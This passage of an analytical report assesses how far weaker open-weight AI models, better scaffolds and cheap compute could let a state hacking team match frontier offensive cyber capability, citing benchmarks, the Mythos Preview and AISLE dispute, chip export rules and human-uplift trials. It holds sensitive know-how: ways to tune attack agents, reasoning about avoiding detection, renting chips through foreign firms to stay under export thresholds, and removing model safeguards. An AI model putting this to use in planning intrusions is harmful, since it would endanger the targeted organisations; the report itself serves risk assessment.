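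V4 Flash needed far more steps to reach that result, averaging 145 tool calls (commands and short programs that the model runs) against 21 for GPT-5.5. It also cost more per solved challenge, at $1.45 against $1.16. These challenges are fairly easy for current models, and because they come from public competitions, some of the solutions may have been in the models' training data. V4 Flash did much worse on harder work. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, a practitioner's test on simulated break-ins with budgets of 5 and 25 million tokens, it did not complete an exploit in any scenario. Combining models was a better use of money in the same test. V4-Pro alone added little to the best open-weight results but raised them when it worked together with another Chinese model, GLM-5.1.

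Kassianik and colleagues also had the models investigate a recorded break-in, and a larger budget helped little on this task. Doubling V4 Flash's budget raised its score from 73.0 to 73.9 percent.

Even on offence, a well-made tool can help more than extra computing power. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes a system built to find and exploit flaws in AI agents, and compares it with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. Codex succeeded on 38.4 percent of the targets with its normal token limit and on 45.8 percent with four times that limit. With the same limit as the specialised system, Codex reached 46.3 percent, while the specialised system reached 59.3 percent. Most of Codex's gain came from the first fourfold increase, and it still trailed by 13 points when the limits were equal. This result suggests that a state should spend part of its budget on better tools before it buys more attempts.

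### Practice before the attack

A team can also have the model improve its own tools. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker gains this way on a tiny budget. The Princeton-led study is an early result on an older model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and its main test came from a hacking contest for high-school students. In the study's scenario, the attacker has an open-weight model and a fixed amount of computing power, but no stronger model to learn from or expert help. The only outside information the attacker gets is whether an attempt succeeded.

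Such an attacker can adapt the agent in five ways. The two familiar ways are to allow more attempts and more rounds of interaction within each attempt. The attacker can also have the model read its last failed attempt and rewrite its instructions for the next one. Before the attack, the model can redesign the agent's workflow (the order in which it plans, uses tools and checks results) and keep the versions that score best on practice problems. Finally, the attacker can retrain the model on its own successful attempts.

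The unmodified agent solved 58 percent of the test problems with one attempt at each. Eight hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, or the equivalent, raised this to over 81 percent for less than $36. Rewriting the agent's instructions worked best. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the improved agent could try each problem repeatedly.

Wei and colleagues retrained the model on only 33 successful attempts, and it then did better on problems it had not practised. When they trained it for longer on the same examples, its answers became less varied, which made repeated attempts less useful. The agent also often got stuck and repeated the same command, a problem that more rounds could not fix.

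A state would have far more than $36, a much better model and its own experts, none of which this study tested. Z.ai's training of GLM-5.3 shows what a company can achieve with similar methods on a much larger scale. The percentages from 2025 probably don't apply to current models, which solve easy contest problems on the first attempt, but the method still applies because hacking provides the clear signal of success it requires.

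### Attempts on a watched network

Almost all of these gains require a target that the attacker can reset. Wei and colleagues call a target stateful if it keeps the effects of earlier actions, as a login page does when it locks an account after several wrong passwords. In their model, the attacker gets one attempt at a stateful target. Retraining and workflow design still help, since the attacker can do both in advance, but they use more computing power than the methods that depend on retries.

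Real networks usually allow more than one attempt, but the attempts aren't independent. If the first fails because the defender has fixed a flaw, the next twenty will fail for the same reason. A failed attempt may also lead the defender to change passwords, close the route or search the whole network. The attacker can also lose a zero-day, because a defender who catches the exploit can have the flaw fixed everywhere, including at the attacker's other targets.

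The risk of detection limits how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose a weaker model succeeds in 10 percent of its attempts, and each failure carries a 20 percent risk of discovery, which ends the operation. Even with unlimited attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 percent. With no risk of discovery, it would approach 100 percent. A stronger model that succeeds in half its attempts would have an 83 percent chance at the same risk of discovery. These rates are invented, but a limit exists whenever failure can end the operation. No amount of computing power raises that limit without also making each attempt more likely to succeed or failures less likely to be discovered.

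A weaker model may also be easier to notice. If it makes up for poor judgement with more actions, as V4 Flash did with its 145 tool calls, the defender has more to see. At an assumed 0.5 percent risk of discovery per action, 21 actions would carry a total risk of about 10 percent, and 145 would carry about 52 percent. Not every tool call touches the target, so the real difference would be smaller. A skilled operator could also stop the agent from taking the steps most likely to be noticed, and rehearsing on a cyber range could remove some mistakes.

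### Money and chips

Money is unlikely to hold a state back. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 71 V4-Pro runs, although V4-Pro did not get as far. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12.

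RAND puts the budget for a standard operation by a leading state agency at up to $10 million. That would buy about 217,000 range runs with GLM-5.2. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the 2,302 attempts needed would cost about $106,000. Even very long tasks are affordable. UK AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour, and billions for work that takes a week. A billion tokens cost about $460 at GLM-5.2's price.

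The chips are harder to count, because UK AISI gives prices but not machine time. Renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, according to an index in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that rate, the whole $10 million would rent about 160 chips for a year. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's article that draws on work by the Center for a New American Security, reports an estimate that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of about 390,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips in 2026. Even if that estimate is much too high and replacing one B300 takes several H200s, a government could find enough chips for one operation. It could also import some, since the United States began in January to consider licences for H200-class exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal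 (Federal Register, 2026).

A billion dollars, RAND's upper limit for a top-priority operation, would rent nearly 16,000 B300 chips for a year. The supply of chips would start to matter if a state ran dozens of large operations at once, or searched permanently for flaws in all widely used software, because it would then compete with Chinese companies for the chips they need to train new models.

American policy has recently targeted another source of computing power, rented chips outside China. The US Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS (2026), wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments, and its new rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use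 them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide such a service have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed, and counts linked data centres together. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which covers an earlier American rule, equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so the new threshold is about 760 of those chips, or fewer of the faster ones sold today. A single hacking operation might still fit under it, particularly if the team rented from several unconnected data centres. The team could also hide its involvement by renting through a company with headquarters elsewhere, or use chips in China.

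The rule matters far more for training. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the usual six months between its major releases could stretch to a year or longer if it lost its overseas computing power entirely. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One of the newspaper's sources blamed this partly on American companies' better protection against distillation, and thought the chip rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says it performs like models three or four times that size.

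These accounts come from unnamed people and describe the companies' fears rather than observed effects, because the rule was only a week old. If Moonshot's interval doubled, a state that depended on its models might have to use a year-old model instead of a six-month-old one. On UK AISI's earlier trend, time horizons grow by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. By the rough exchange rate above, a state could make up that difference on offline work by using about four times the tokens, which it could easily afford. Extra tokens would not make up the difference in the same way on a network where each failure risks discovery.

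## Small models in expert-built tools against Claude Mythos Preview

Custom tools may be the cheapest input for a state to improve, because it can reuse them. In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability, and the security company AISLE replied that small models in a well-built system could find the same software flaws. The dispute produced much of the public evidence on how far custom tools can make up for a weaker model.

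### What Anthropic showed

Anthropic's own scaffold was simple. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and used a one-paragraph prompt to ask the model to find a security flaw. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most promising. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

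| Target | What Mythos Preview found | What it achieved with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | A 27-year-old flaw in the network code | A remote crash |
| FFmpeg, a video library | A 16-year-old memory flaw | A crash; a full exploit looked difficult |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | A 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server | Full control from the internet, without a login |
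| Linux kernel | Many memory flaws, a lot of them reachable remotely | Full control for someone who already has an ordinary account; no remote exploit after several thousand scans |
| Software that keeps customers apart on shared cloud machines | A memory flaw | No working exploit |
| Every major web browser | Several flaws in each exploit | Working exploits, some of them extended with human help |

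The model wrote the FreeBSD exploit without human help after the first request. It also worked alone on a list of 100 known Linux flaws, picking 40 and writing working exploits for more than half of those. In the browsers, it found and combined the building blocks for exploits without help, and researchers then worked with it to make the exploits more severe. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, which is expensive for a single user. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings.

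Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In single runs on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets and Opus 4.6 of none. Most of the improvement was therefore in exploiting flaws. Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret.

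### AISLE's reply

Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, published a reply, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within two days. He extracted the flawed functions from FreeBSD and OpenBSD and gave them to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. The models had no tools, and each gave a single response. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens and has 3.6 billion active parameters (the weights it uses to process each token).

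The OpenBSD flaw was much harder to identify, because it depends on a very large number wrapping around and being treated as a small one. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 5.1 billion active parameters, identified the core of the flaw, and Kimi K2 partly identified it. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the OpenBSD code as safe, although it had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly.

Fort concluded that the system around the model matters more than the model. He pointed out that Anthropic's scaffold, much like AISLE's, ranks files, runs many copies of the model and checks the results. A cheap model can read every file in a program, so coverage may make up for weaker reasoning about each one. AISLE has a reason to understate the model's importance because it sells such a system, and Anthropic has a reason to overstate it.

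Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part of the search by isolating the code. He had also given the models hints. The OpenBSD prompt named the faulty comparison and told them to think about numbers wrapping around, according to a penetration tester's review, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*. Fort accepted that his results were an upper bound on what the models would do alone, but argued that a good scaffold would isolate the code too. His argument answers the objection about isolation better than the one about hints, because a scaffold would have to guess the right hint among many.

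Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five larger models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without such hints. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran each model eight times on the whole files containing the two flaws, and none found either flaw reliably. When shown only the flawed FreeBSD function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the problem every time. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reported better results with an open-source agent. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD finding, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one, but neither fully reproduced the FFmpeg finding.

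A more damaging objection was about false alarms. After a reader found that one small model still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs but also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18, so they often failed to tell the two apart. If one function in a thousand has a real flaw, a scan with those rates would flag about 667 functions for every real flaw it found. A real scan would probably do better, because ordinary code looks less suspicious than a freshly repaired function.

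Fort also did not have the models build anything. They gave sensible explanations of how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none proposed delivering the long payload in pieces to fit it into a small space, as Mythos Preview had done. Some suggested other methods, which nobody tested. Fort suggested that this creative step may be where a model like Mythos Preview has an advantage, and that tools would narrow the gap.

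### From one function to a whole kernel

AISLE next built a scanner that examines every file instead of starting from isolated code. Fort's *System Over Model* describes it as a short program with three stages. A small model first writes a briefing on the file, then uses the briefing to look for flaws, and finally reviews each suspected flaw several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence.

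The scanner largely eliminated the false alarms on the FreeBSD file. With a bare prompt, GPT-OSS-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters, had flagged both the flawed function and the repaired one every time, in three runs each. In the scanner, it found the flaw in two runs out of three and raised no false alarm about that flaw in the repaired file. Because the weights were the same, this is good evidence that a scaffold can fix a particular weakness, though three runs are very few.

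Fort then ran OpenAI's smallest model, GPT-5.4-nano, over the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost under $100. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review, and AISLE examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Several were real, including a memory flaw, apparently 26 years old, that the FreeBSD team was still investigating. Fort says the scanner would probably miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found with its full system. He does not report that it rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

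*System Over Model, Tested*, by a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar, repeated the test on two open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card. The researcher ran AISLE's scanner on the roughly 50 files of the FreeBSD subsystem with the famous flaw. Both models missed it the first time. Google's Gemma 4 31B hallucinated a safety check, and GPT-OSS-20b recognised the flaw in only one of three review rounds, so the vote discarded it. In further runs on only the file with the flaw, Gemma found it 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b's review kept it 11 times out of 14. Both models could find the flaw, but not reliably, and repeated attempts can fix that kind of weakness.

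Repetition did not remove the false findings. Gemma's first run ended with 30 findings that had passed every review, and only one was a real defect, unrelated to the target. Clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point that an attacker could reach. This cut the list from 30 to five, and when clearbluejar fed in the FreeBSD flaw separately, the new stage kept it all five times. A state team's experts could sort through 30 findings in an afternoon, but not for every subsystem of every program that a lab runs. The extra stage therefore saves the experts' time, which is the team's scarcest resource.

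Mythos Preview's findings needed much less sorting. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that outside firms reviewed 1,900 findings and confirmed 1,726 of them, about 91 percent, as real. The reviewed findings were only a small part of 23,019 candidates. They had also been through Anthropic's own scaffold, so the difference can't be attributed to the model alone.

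AISLE's best evidence is its record on well-guarded software. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* counts 23 previously unknown flaws disclosed in three releases of OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic. AISLE is credited with 20 of them, and some of the 23 were over 25 years old. In the April 2026 release, the only one that credits both AISLE and Anthropic, AISLE had five credits and Anthropic had one, for a flaw that AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. AISLE also has at least five credits in curl, a program that transfers data on billions of devices. A Mythos scan of curl reported five flaws as confirmed, but curl's maintainers accepted one, of low severity.

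These counts show that AISLE's system is excellent at finding flaws, but they are less informative about weak models, because AISLE used many models, including some of Anthropic's, and its experts spent months on OpenSSL. We don't know how much effort Anthropic put into the same code. Anthropic has the better record on Firefox, where Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in version 150, according to LWN's *Firefox*. Fort says that AISLE does not claim to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

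### What a scaffold does

First, a scaffold controls which parts of a program the model examines. An agent left alone in a large program tends to follow one idea and fill its working memory. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, estimates in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that a single session on 100,000 lines of code usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of what an attacker could target. It instead runs about 50 agents at once, each looking for one kind of attack in one part of the code. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a network-management program. One autonomous tool missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, and frontier models found it only some of the time. A local model found it every time, using a simple scaffold that went through the code file by file.

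Automatic checks make up for a model's tendency to report more than it has demonstrated. For memory flaws, the scaffold can run the program and test whether it crashes in the predicted way. All 112 Firefox flaws that Anthropic found with Opus 4.6 and checked this way turned out to be real. The method works less well for a missing permission check, because the program does not crash when it shows one customer another customer's data.

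When a program cannot check the answer, a scaffold can use a second agent to argue against the first. Cloudflare gives this second agent a different prompt and does not let it add its own findings, and found that it catches noise that an agent misses when reviewing its own work. In another stage, which Cloudflare considers the most important, the scaffold checks whether an attacker can reach the flaw from outside.

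Long tasks require memory outside the model. Niels Provos built a system in which agents write everything they learn into a shared journal, and each new agent starts with an empty working memory and reads what it needs from the journal. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, he reports that the open-weight GLM-5.1 used this system to find an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library. GLM-5.1 averaged 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for Anthropic's models. A smaller open model could not run the workflow, so the system only helps models capable enough to use it.

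A scaffold can also make a model more cautious on a network. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested three models on a practice network that used Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts. Without the scaffold, every model issued at least one command that would have locked accounts on a real network, and in two runs the model tried to copy the whole password database unnecessarily. The scaffold limited login attempts, required proof that each step had worked before the next, and made the agent choose another route when it got stuck. Avoiding these mistakes gives defenders fewer chances to notice the attack, though the study did not measure detection.

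Some scaffolds contain so much expertise that the model contributes little. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) put a model with only 1.2 billion parameters into a pipeline with hand-written search patterns, prepared exploits and automatic crash checks. The pipeline found all nine flaws planted in a test program. Without the hand-made parts, the model found none that a crash could confirm. A state agency has plenty of people who can write such parts, but such a pipeline will probably find only the sorts of flaw its builders already know well.

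### When both models get the same scaffold

Scaffolds, like computing power, narrow the gap only if they help weaker models more than stronger ones, which they often do in finding flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested how well four models found flaws in a production program whose flaws were not public. It compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that included a map of how the program's functions connect. It weighted confirmed flaws by severity and averaged two runs.

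| Model | Gain from the better prompt and map |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, small and open-weight | 86% |
| GLM-5.1, mid-range and open-weight | 36% |
| Composer-2.5, cheap but strong | 20% |
| GPT-5.5, frontier | 2% |

GPT-5.5 could apparently work out most of what the map showed on its own, but it raised fewer false alarms when given the map. In a wider test of 24 combinations of model and software, some cheap models found about as much as frontier models at a tenth of the cost. Of 265 confirmed flaws, the most productive combination found only about 60 percent over two runs, and 14 percent were each found by only one model. A team that runs several weaker models may therefore find flaws that the defender's single best model has missed. These results all come from one program, and they don't cover exploits.

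Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (June 2026) is less informative than its title suggests. It tested how well models find missing permission checks and scored them by F1, which combines the share of reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws found.

| Model | Basic prompt or general coding agent | Semgrep's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 53% |
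| GLM-5.2 | 39% | Not tested |

GLM-5.2 beat both American models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, when none of them had Semgrep's scaffold, which lists the places where a web application accepts requests and points the model at them. The scaffold helped the strong models a great deal, nearly doubling Opus 4.8's score and tripling GPT-5.5's. Semgrep did not test GLM-5.2 with the scaffold, so it is unknown whether doing so would have widened or closed the gap. Semgrep, which sells the winning scaffold, also warns that these results come from one run on one task.

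In August, Semgrep tested Mythos itself on the same kind of flaw. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) found that Mythos identified only 20 of 144 real flaws, fewer than GLM-5.2, and ranked 15th out of 17 configurations. But Mythos was available only inside an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored it differently. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in its best scaffold as in its worst, so a poor result for Mythos in one product is weak evidence about the model.

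Hacktron's *Open weight models vs frontier models* comes closer to a fair test. The company ran eight models one at a time in its own scaffold to search the same program. The open-weight models still narrowly trailed the best frontier models. General-purpose scaffolds seem to make less difference. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can tell if known flaws in software components endanger a given program. It found that switching between two general-purpose agents changed the cost far more than the accuracy.

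In the spring, using the same scaffold did not enable other models to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. When Cloudflare ran other frontier models through the scaffold it used for Mythos Preview, they found a fair number of the same flaws and sometimes reasoned well about them, but did not join the pieces into a working attack. Similarly, GLM-5.1 found and confirmed the flaw for Provos, but he used Opus 4.7 and his own guidance to establish how much control it would give an attacker. Chinese models also finished no browser exploits in the official tests in July.

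A much larger search might get further. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, a system that repeatedly redesigns the scaffold and keeps what works. Using an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed them all. Two were critical because they let an attacker break out of the browser's restricted process. The search ran on 192 chips for a week, which would cost about $230,000 at the November rental price for Nvidia's B300. An attacker would still have to turn such flaws into a complete exploit.

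Network attacks offer older evidence that the scaffold can matter more than the model. Carnegie Mellon University's *Incalmo* (2025) let a model plan an attack in broad steps and gave each step to a specialised agent to carry out. In 40 test networks, leading models with earlier tools mostly failed. With Incalmo, even Anthropic's small Haiku 3.5 succeeded in most of them, and successful attacks took under an hour and cost at most $15. But since 2025 the best models have become able to do much of this planning themselves. Mythos Preview, for example, completed UK AISI's simulated corporate network without specialised agents.

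Scaffolds also lose value as models improve. PentesterLab (2026) reported in August that Winfunc, a team that found six flaws in the NGINX web server with open models, was removing parts of its system. It did so because newer models no longer needed detailed instructions on how to trace an attacker's input through a program. Winfunc kept the parts that coordinate work, remove duplicates and validate findings. This partly helps a state with a weaker model, because the open models it uses are also improving and will need less of its experts' time.

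The strongest models can now build such tools themselves. The security company Trail of Bits had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber test zlib, a widely used compression library, by fuzzing it (feeding it huge amounts of malformed input and watching for crashes). Trail of Bits reports in *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) that the model set up the whole campaign and found several serious issues without human help, a job that used to require a specialist. Cloudflare likewise used Mythos Preview to improve the scaffold it ran the model in. A lab with the best model can therefore produce specialised tools quickly, and a state's own tools will give it an edge mainly where they contain knowledge the model lacks, such as unpublished techniques or details of the target's network.

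## Trials of how much AI helps novices and experts

The objection relies most on a state's people, who also supply the knowledge built into its tools. Researchers measure what people gain from AI by giving the same hacking tasks to participants with and without it. Many of these trials also compare novices with experienced participants, and readers easily confuse how much a person gains from AI with how capable that person is when using it.

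A pair of invented success rates illustrates the difference.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| Expert | 70% | 85% | 15 points |

The novice gains more points and succeeds five times as often as before, but the expert still succeeds more than three times as often as the novice. Who gains more depends on the measure, because the expert's failure rate halves while the novice's falls by only about a fifth.

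For a lab guarding its weights, the 85 percent matters most because that is what it has to defend against. The expert's gain of 15 points measures how much the attackers would lose if they had no model. A gain close to zero would support the small-margin version of the claim, in which the model adds little, but it would not make the experts any less dangerous.

The ideal trial would give two groups of equally skilled experts different models, one weaker and one stronger, and compare how far each group got. Most trials so far compare people who have AI with people who don't.

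### RAND's trial and retest

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, which RAND ran for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial concerned attackers below expert level, so RAND recruited novices and a more technical group. They attempted three attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into an operating system, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half of the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

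AI helped the participants surprisingly little. Most of the differences in completion rates for the chains were statistically insignificant, meaning chance could explain them. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were also insignificant. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

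The samples were too small to measure a modest effect. If the two skill groups were equally large, each comparison involved about 39 people with AI and 39 without. Chance alone often produces differences of 10 points between groups of that size. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether novices really gained more than technical participants.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think that it gave novices some basic skills and the motivation to continue, without making them better at every later step. The models also refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40 percent of those participants had to follow up three or more times. A state team that runs an open-weight model with its safeguards removed would not lose time to such refusals.

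RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in less than an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had up to eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person intervened only when a process hung.

RAND's retest used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots. A person who uses a chatbot has to run each command, copy back the error message and decide which suggestion to follow, so a novice can fail even when the model can produce the answer. An agent does all of this itself. The retest can't separate the effects of these two changes, but it does show that the human skill needed for these challenges fell within months from more than most participants had to almost none.

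GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short tasks, so a state could probably have repeated RAND's result with an open-weight model by June. However, its experts would have added nothing, because a novice with the same model could have done it too. Expertise helps only with work that the model cannot yet do alone.

No defender was watching during the retest, and RAND concludes that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. One model also used progress that a different model had left behind on the target, which saved time and money and made at least one run easier than a fresh start. RAND treats this as a warning about systems that their owners have only partly repaired after an attack.

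### The NeuroGrid contest

Most of RAND's participants were too inexperienced to show how much AI helps very good hackers. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest that the training company Hack The Box held in November 2025, had participants with a much wider range of skill. It had 36 challenges in nine fields. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams, counting only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

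| Teams compared | How many times as often AI-assisted teams solved a challenge | How many times as fast they solved it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

Among the top-ranked teams, those using AI had a smaller lead in challenges solved but a larger lead in speed. If the gain in speed carried over to real operations, 100 state hackers could do the work of about 400 on tasks they can already complete. The lab's security experts would also get faster, and they would be using a better model.

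Mitchell (2026) reports in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5 percent slower than comparable teams without it. The teams with AI often got stuck in unproductive loops, which Hack The Box attributes to poor supervision and too little practice with the tools. Supervising an agent evidently takes skill, at least with the agents of late 2025.

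The advantage also varied with difficulty. It was 2.4 on the easiest challenges, peaked at 3.89 on medium ones and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. Together, the AI-assisted teams solved 33 of the 36 challenges. The best of them solved 32, while the best human team solved all 36.

That last comparison is weak evidence that human expertise beats AI, because there were eight times as many human-only teams. If AI had made no difference and teams in both groups were equally good, the best team would still have been a human-only one about 89 percent of the time. The result does show that some people, the kind a state agency tries to hire, could solve problems that no supervised agent in the contest solved.

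Hack The Box calculated its headline figure of 3.2 in an unusual way, by dividing the AI-assisted teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate for each challenge and then averaging the 36 ratios. If two AI-assisted teams and four human-only teams solve a hard challenge, its ratio is about four, and it counts as much as the ratio for a challenge that hundreds of teams solved. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI-assisted teams solved 27 percent of challenges and human-only teams solved 16 percent, a ratio of only 1.7.

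Teams also chose whether to use AI. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved none, so many were probably casual entrants. A team that sets up an agent for a contest is likely to be more committed and technically skilled to begin with. If Hack The Box took the top 5 percent of each group, the elite comparison also involved only six AI-assisted teams and about 48 human-only ones.

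Hack The Box sells training in security and AI use, and its briefing advises companies to buy more of both. Some of the briefing's conclusions go beyond its data. For example, the company says elite human teams nearly matched AI-assisted ones in coding and reverse engineering, but its ratios for those fields are 2.09 and 2.17, both above the elite average of 1.69.

### Understanding a program without its source code

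Reverse engineering is a good test of expertise because attackers often have only the compiled version of a target's software. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 self-described experts, with six years of experience on average, and 24 novices, with two. Each participant analysed two small programs and had AI help with one of them, chosen at random. They worked in IDA Pro, a standard tool that turns machine code back into something close to source code, and could not run the programs. The AI could summarise or rename functions, look for flaws and answer questions.

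Participants then explained in writing how they would get a protected file out of each program. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 8 and divided the score by the time taken, calling the result the "understanding rate". Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a gain of 98 percent using the unrounded figures. The experts' rate did not change significantly. With AI, the novices' rate was no longer significantly different from the experts'.

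This is the clearest measured case of novices gaining more than experts, but the novices did not become experts. Finding no significant difference between two small groups does not prove they are equal. Someone who notices a few things quickly can also have the same rate as someone who works out nearly everything. Over all sessions, with and without AI, experts averaged 4.8 points and novices 3.1, in about the same time. This gap matters because an attacker who understands only part of a program may not find a way in.

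The AI was most useful on standard components. When a function implemented a well-known algorithm, the AI named it correctly 85 percent of the time and people did so 66 percent of the time. On the programs' other functions, the AI scored 57 percent and people 65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A lab's in-house software contains a lot of custom code, so this pattern favours a team with its own experts.

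EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, reports that participants followed false leads from the AI in about 20 percent of sessions. Some took up to twice as long as they otherwise would have because they were looking for flaws that did not exist. Experts were among those most affected. If all of these sessions had taken twice as long, the average session would have been 20 percent longer, enough to cancel out a moderate gain elsewhere. EURECOM compares its findings with a METR trial in which experienced software developers were 19 percent slower when they could use AI tools from early 2025.

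The best participants asked the AI for a summary when they first opened a function and then renamed things by hand. Their understanding rate was about 63 percent higher than that of people who asked late or repeatedly.

The study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old. In October 2026, *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues) tested nine newer models, working alone, on the same two programs. It used a seven-point scale and compared the models with the ten best human performers on each program.

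| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (small, open-weight) | 3.2 | 3.4 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best humans on both programs. They took about 11 minutes per program, while the humans took 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second. Kimi K3 did as well as the other two, although it had produced no finished browser exploit in the official tests that summer. The gap between models no longer seems to matter much for understanding a small program. Both programs had only 26 functions, though, and Doria and colleagues found that many real programs are too large for a model to read at once.

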